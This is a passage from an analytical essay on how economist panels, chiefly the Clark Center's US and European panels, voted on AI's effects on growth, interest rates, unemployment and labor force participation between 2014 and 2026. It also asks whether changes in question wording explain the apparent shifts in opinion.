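Nicholas Bloom of Stanford was the only member of the European panel to oppose the first 2023 statement, strongly disagreeing with a confidence of 10. On the Clark Center page he argued that GDP growth had been slowing since the 1950s, despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years was "far too fast for any big invention to change GDP". The second point doesn't quite fit the statement, which allowed up to 30 years. On the US page, Eric Maskin of Harvard similarly explained that he voted "uncertain" because he thought a very substantial rise in growth was likely eventually but might take longer than ten years. Some panelists may therefore have been answering something close to the later,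 ten-year statement.

The comparison with the internet was harder because economists still disagree about how the internet affected growth. Thaler disagreed with the statement, asking why AI should make a difference if the internet and smartphones together "did not move the needle". Kenneth Judd of Stanford agreed with it. He reasoned that AI will let firms produce with fewer inputs, which shows up directly in measured growth, while the benefits of services such as Google and Facebook are harder to measure.

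Not everyone who agreed with this second statement was optimistic. Autor agreed that AI was potentially "an even bigger deal than the Internet" for industrialized countries, but the potential for harm made him unsure that it would bring faster growth.

The totals barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, but some individuals changed their answers. Blanchard was uncertain in 2023, warning that apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured productivity. In late 2025 he agreed, and thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Over ten years, that would make productivity about 5% higher than it would otherwise be. Acemoglu, also uncertain in 2023, came to think substantial growth unlikely. He argued that the applications needed to raise productivity did not exist yet, and that complex organizations would take time to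 adopt them.

Syverson expected substantial gains but thought the statistics would probably understate them at first and overstate them later. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend time and money on training and reorganization, and official data mostly leave out the value of that investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment pays off. If Syverson is right, weak early productivity figures would not be good evidence against AI's long-run effect.

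Several panelists doubted that everyone would benefit from higher average income per head. Jan Pieter Krahnen of Frankfurt wrote on the European Clark Center page that incomes might rise for people whose jobs fit well with AI and fall for the rest. James Stock of Harvard wrote on the US page that his answer was about national income, which includes corporate profits. He was less confident that AI would raise personal income.

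### Interest rates over the next two years

The Clark Center (2026) also surveyed a different group of economists, mostly specialists in macroeconomics and finance, in February 2026. Of the 45 respondents, only Stock was on the US panel and only Yuriy Gorodnichenko of Berkeley was on the European one. One question was how the AI boom would affect the neutral real interest rate over the next two years. This is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down.

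AI could raise the neutral rate if companies borrow heavily to build data centers, or if households expect to be richer and save less. Kevin Warsh, then Donald Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had argued that an AI productivity boom would instead let the central bank cut interest rates without raising prices. Most of the economists expected little effect, with almost 60% saying they thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, according to a Financial Times report quoted in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. Their answers covered only two years, so an economist could expect little effect in that time and still expect AI to raise growth substantially by 2035.

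## Did economists change their minds, or did the questions change?

Some press coverage in 2026 described economists as having changed their minds about AI and jobs. One example is *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted. The Clark Center polls seem to fit this description. In 2014, 88% of the US panel's weighted vote went to the view that automation had not reduced employment, while in 2026 almost two-thirds went to "uncertain" on AI and unemployment.

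The panel never rejected the idea that future machines could cause lasting unemployment. When it first voted on a forecast, in 2017, more members agreed than disagreed. The apparent move from rejection to uncertainty comes mostly from comparing a vote about the past with a vote about the future. The move from agreement to uncertainty between 2017 and 2026 is harder to attribute to a change in the question, although the wording changed then too.

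### Three different statements

| | 2014 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | US history | The future, with no deadline | The next ten years |
| Technology | Automation | Robots and AI | AI |
| Outcome | Employment | Number of people unemployed for long periods | Unemployment rates |
| Institutions and training | As they were | Held fixed | Free to change |

Individual economists' answers in 2014 had little to do with their answers in 2017. Of the 34 who agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment, 28 took a position in 2017. Twelve of them (43%) agreed that robots and AI would substantially raise long-term unemployment, eight were uncertain and eight disagreed. Among the nine other panelists who took a position in 2017, four (44%) agreed. Nine people is a tiny group, but there is no sign that economists who thought automation had not reduced employment were less likely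 to predict higher unemployment.

In 2014, Oliver Hart of Harvard agreed that automation had not reduced employment. He commented on the Initiative on Global Markets page that there had been "temporary displacement" but that workers had found jobs elsewhere. His comments from 2017 and 2026, described earlier, hardly differ from this one, even though in 2017 he agreed that long-term unemployment would rise, which looks like a change of mind.

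The condition in the 2017 statement that institutions and job training stay fixed probably raised agreement. The Economic Society of Australia polled its own National Economic Panel a month later, and several members commented on this condition in *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017). John Quiggin, who agreed with the statement, called the condition "the crucial factor" because he thought Australia's existing institutions weakened workers' bargaining power. Tony Makin was uncertain and thought it unrealistic to assume that training would stay the same as workers lost their jobs. Saul Eslake disagreed, but said he had not read the condition too narrowly.

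In an overview with the same title, Jeff Borland of the University of Melbourne explained why the condition matters. Past technological change did little harm to total employment because workers adapted their skills, for example by getting more education. In 2026 panelists could assume that training would adapt again, so an economist with the same beliefs about machines had less reason to agree than in 2017.

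### Workers who stop looking for jobs

All the forecasts were about unemployment, and people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Take 100 adults, of whom 59 have jobs and three are looking for one. The labor force is 62 people, and the unemployment rate is

$$\frac{3}{59 + 3} \approx 5\%.$$

Now suppose four workers lose their jobs to AI. If they all look for new ones, unemployment rises to 11% (7 out of 62). If none of them look, the labor force shrinks to 58 and unemployment stays at about 5% (3 out of 58).

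Several panelists expect something closer to the second case. Robert Shimer of Chicago gave this as his reason for disagreeing in 2017. In the same poll, Robert Hall of Stanford voted "uncertain" and commented that the labor force had so far shrunk only a bit but could shrink much more. In 2026 Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth commented that labor-displacing technologies have historically reduced labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation more likely, "but who knows". Two of the Australians who disagreed in 2017, Deborah Cobb-Clark and Paul Frijters, made much the same point.

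So panelists who vote against higher unemployment are not always predicting that AI will leave few people without work. But this problem affects both the 2017 and 2026 polls, so it can explain the fall in agreement only if more panelists thought this way in 2026 than in 2017. That is possible, since neither Hurst nor Stock was on the panel in 2017.

### The same panelists in 2017 and 2026

With so few members, individual votes matter a lot. In 2017, 37 members took a position, so each vote counted for 2.7 percentage points. Weighting by confidence can make a vote count for more. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, and her vote made up about five of the 31 percentage points of weighted uncertainty.

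The membership also changed. Of the 45 people on the panel in early 2014, 35 were still on it in May 2026. But turnover cannot account for the fall in agreement since 2017. Twenty-eight of the economists who took a position in 2017 also responded in 2026, and these are their weighted votes from 2017 compared with the full panel's:

| Weighted share, September 2017 | Full panel (37) | Those who responded again in 2026 (28) |
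|---|---|---|
| Agree | 43% | 47% |
| Uncertain | 31% | 35% |
| Disagree | 26% | 18% |

The economists who stayed on the panel had been slightly more pessimistic than the panel as a whole. They include the 13 who agreed in 2017, most of whom must have changed their answers.

Six of these 13 commented on the 2026 unemployment statement. Hart and Steven Kaplan expected people to find work, and Eric Maskin thought it was too soon to tell. Larry Samuelson of Yale had agreed in 2017 with a confidence of 8, but in 2026 he thought AI would probably open up many new types of jobs, as earlier innovations had.

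The other two were still worried, but about other outcomes. In 2017, Kenneth Judd of Stanford had predicted longer job searches. In 2026 he expected many workers to suffer large wage losses and some older ones to retire early, and wrote that unemployment was "not indicative of long-run impacts". Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought there could be "a lot of underemployment", which usually means that people work fewer hours than they want or in jobs below their skills. The drop in agreement therefore seems to reflect both doubt about mass unemployment and concern about outcomes the statement didn't cover.

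### Why panelists vote "uncertain"

Average confidence fell from 6.8 on the 2014 employment statement to 5.3 on the 2017 one, mostly because the same people were less sure. Among the 32 economists who rated their confidence both times, the average fell from 6.8 to 5.6. Eighteen gave a lower number in 2017, six gave a higher one and eight gave the same.

Economists may have been less sure because there was less evidence. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analyzed the US panel's votes on 80 statements up to October 2012, grouping the statements by how much academic research existed on each. On statements with a large literature, the share of "uncertain" votes was 25 percentage points lower than on statements with none, and panelists rated their confidence about 1.1 points higher.

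The change from 2014 to 2017 fits this pattern. Economic historians have studied past mechanization at length, while nobody had data on the effects of future robots. If we count "no opinion" as "uncertain" and leave out people who did not answer, as Gordon and Dahl did, uncertainty rose from 17% in 2014 to 34% in 2017. That rise is smaller than the gap they found between well-studied and unstudied topics, so the change in topic could explain it without anyone having become more worried.

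The same finding makes the 2026 results more surprising. Economists researched AI and work extensively after 2017, which should have reduced uncertainty, but the weighted uncertain share roughly doubled. This is one of the better arguments that something real changed. The counterargument is that the AI of 2026 was a new subject, and the early studies of it disagreed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes one study that found falling employment among young US workers in jobs exposed to AI. Another found similar declines in Denmark, but no strong link to firms' adoption of the technology.

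Politics might also affect the votes. Gordon and Dahl found no evidence of opposing camps on the panel. But Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalyzed the panel's votes by looking for answers that tended to go together, and found a dimension running from support for free markets to support for government intervention. Economists' positions on it were related to their party ties and university departments. The paper also cites earlier work by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales that found links between ideology and votes on some politically charged statements.

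The disagreement is partly about what counts as consensus. Van Gunten and colleagues point out that a panel will appear united or divided depending on whether the pollster picks controversial topics. The Clark Center asked about an uncontroversial topic in 2014 and a controversial one in 2017.

### What "uncertain" leaves out

An economist might vote "uncertain" whether they think the chance of a large rise in unemployment is 15% or 50%. One who moves from "agree" to "uncertain" may have lowered their estimate from 70% to 40%, while one who moves from "disagree" to "uncertain" may have raised theirs from 5% to 40%. Both moves add to the uncertain share, though the first economist has become less worried and the second more.

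Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for numbers. From October 2025 to February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey took about eight hours to complete. For growth and labor force participation, economists gave a central forecast and a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

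They also gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. On average, they gave 39% to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant. They gave 47% to the moderate scenario, in which it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an expert five days, and 14% to the rapid scenario, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario between 7% and 20%.

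The economists then forecast the US economy overall and under each of the three scenarios. The overall and rapid-progress forecasts were:

| Median forecast by economists | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61% | 59% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58% | 55% |

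For comparison, growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Much of the expected fall in participation comes from aging and other trends unrelated to AI. To separate out those trends, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation still falls to about 59% by 2050. The gap of about four points equals roughly 10 million workers.

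The economists expected a much smaller effect on unemployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that they forecast 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario, lower than the rate in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Many of these economists could therefore reject a statement predicting a substantial rise in unemployment while still expecting AI to push millions of people out of the labor force.

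The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their median 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth in 2045–2049 and 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' long-run disagreements were mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

A made-up example shows how this could matter for the Clark polls. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance. One thinks a large rise in unemployment has a 60% chance in that case and a 5% chance otherwise, which gives

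$$0.14 \times 0.60 + 0.86 \times 0.05 \approx 13\%.$$

The other puts those chances at 90% and 30%, which gives about 38%. They agree about the technology, and although one's estimate is three times the other's, both could reasonably answer "uncertain".

The study can't be used to work out the Clark panelists' own probabilities. The researchers invited the whole US panel as part of a group of well-known economists, but only two people from that group are among the 69. The participants were also younger and more European than the economists invited. The researchers partly corrected for this by weighting. They surveyed people only once, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

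### Other panels of economists

The Australian vote in October 2017 helps show how much the results depend on the choice of panel. Of the 33 economists who responded, 19 disagreed that robots and AI would substantially raise long-term unemployment, eight were uncertain and six (18%) agreed. A month earlier, 43% of the US economists who took a position had agreed with an almost identically worded statement. That 25-point gap isn't much smaller than the 34-point fall in US agreement over the next nine years.

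Borland thought the Americans had put more weight on the condition that institutions stay fixed. He also suggested that Australians were more optimistic because they had not recently lived through anything like the Great Recession. If he was right about the recession, some of the US panel's pessimism in 2017 may have been about the American labor market rather than robots.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reports on a survey of European economists by the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 29 who answered a question about how AI would affect unemployment in high-income countries over the next decade, 63% expected no effect, 27% expected an increase and two people expected a decrease.

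The survey recorded each economist's confidence separately from the prediction, and more than half said they were not confident, although the predictions alone look much more confident than the US panel's vote in 2026. Andrea Ferrero of Oxford expected unemployment to rise in the short run and perhaps fall in the long run, but added, "I'm just not sure." Many of these economists might have chosen "uncertain" on a Clark Center ballot. If so, uncertainty about AI and unemployment was already widespread in 2023, and the 2026 poll made it easier to see.

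A small survey from June 2026 also produced more definite answers. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Economists had no settled view in mid-2026, but most of those surveyed did not expect net job losses.

### Signs of a real shift

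Some economists say they changed their minds. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago told the New York Times that he was fairly skeptical when ChatGPT came out. He changed his view in late 2024, after OpenAI released a model that could work through problems step by step, and came to think AI could be an event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But the same article reports that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market. None of the economists it quotes was on the US panel in 2026, so it is evidence about the wider profession, not the people who voted.

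More direct evidence came in July 2026, two months after the US poll, when Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and three colleagues published a short statement. They warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement with more than 200 signatures, including those of 16 Nobel laureates. Almost 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

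At least two of them, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, were on the US panel. The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the center's co-directors, including both economists, signed. In the 2017 vote on long-term unemployment, Autor disagreed and Acemoglu was uncertain. Acemoglu now says that recent advances have made him more worried about disruption in the near term (Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026).

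Still, signing the statement is weak evidence that an economist's forecast changed. Its claims about the future use "may" and "could", and Axios says it drew broad support because it was "tight and vague". Someone who puts the chance of mass job losses at 10% could sign it, since a 10% chance of something that serious is a good reason to prepare. An economist who disagreed with the Clark Center's unemployment statement in May could have signed in July without changing their mind.

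The signatories also agreed on more than a forecast. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution accepted that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but objected to policymakers trying to steer it "before they have any idea what they're doing". Acemoglu argued that AI needs redirecting because companies are trying to build systems that replace people in meaningful work. They disagree mainly about what governments should do while the effects are unknown, which none of the Clark Center's unemployment statements covered.
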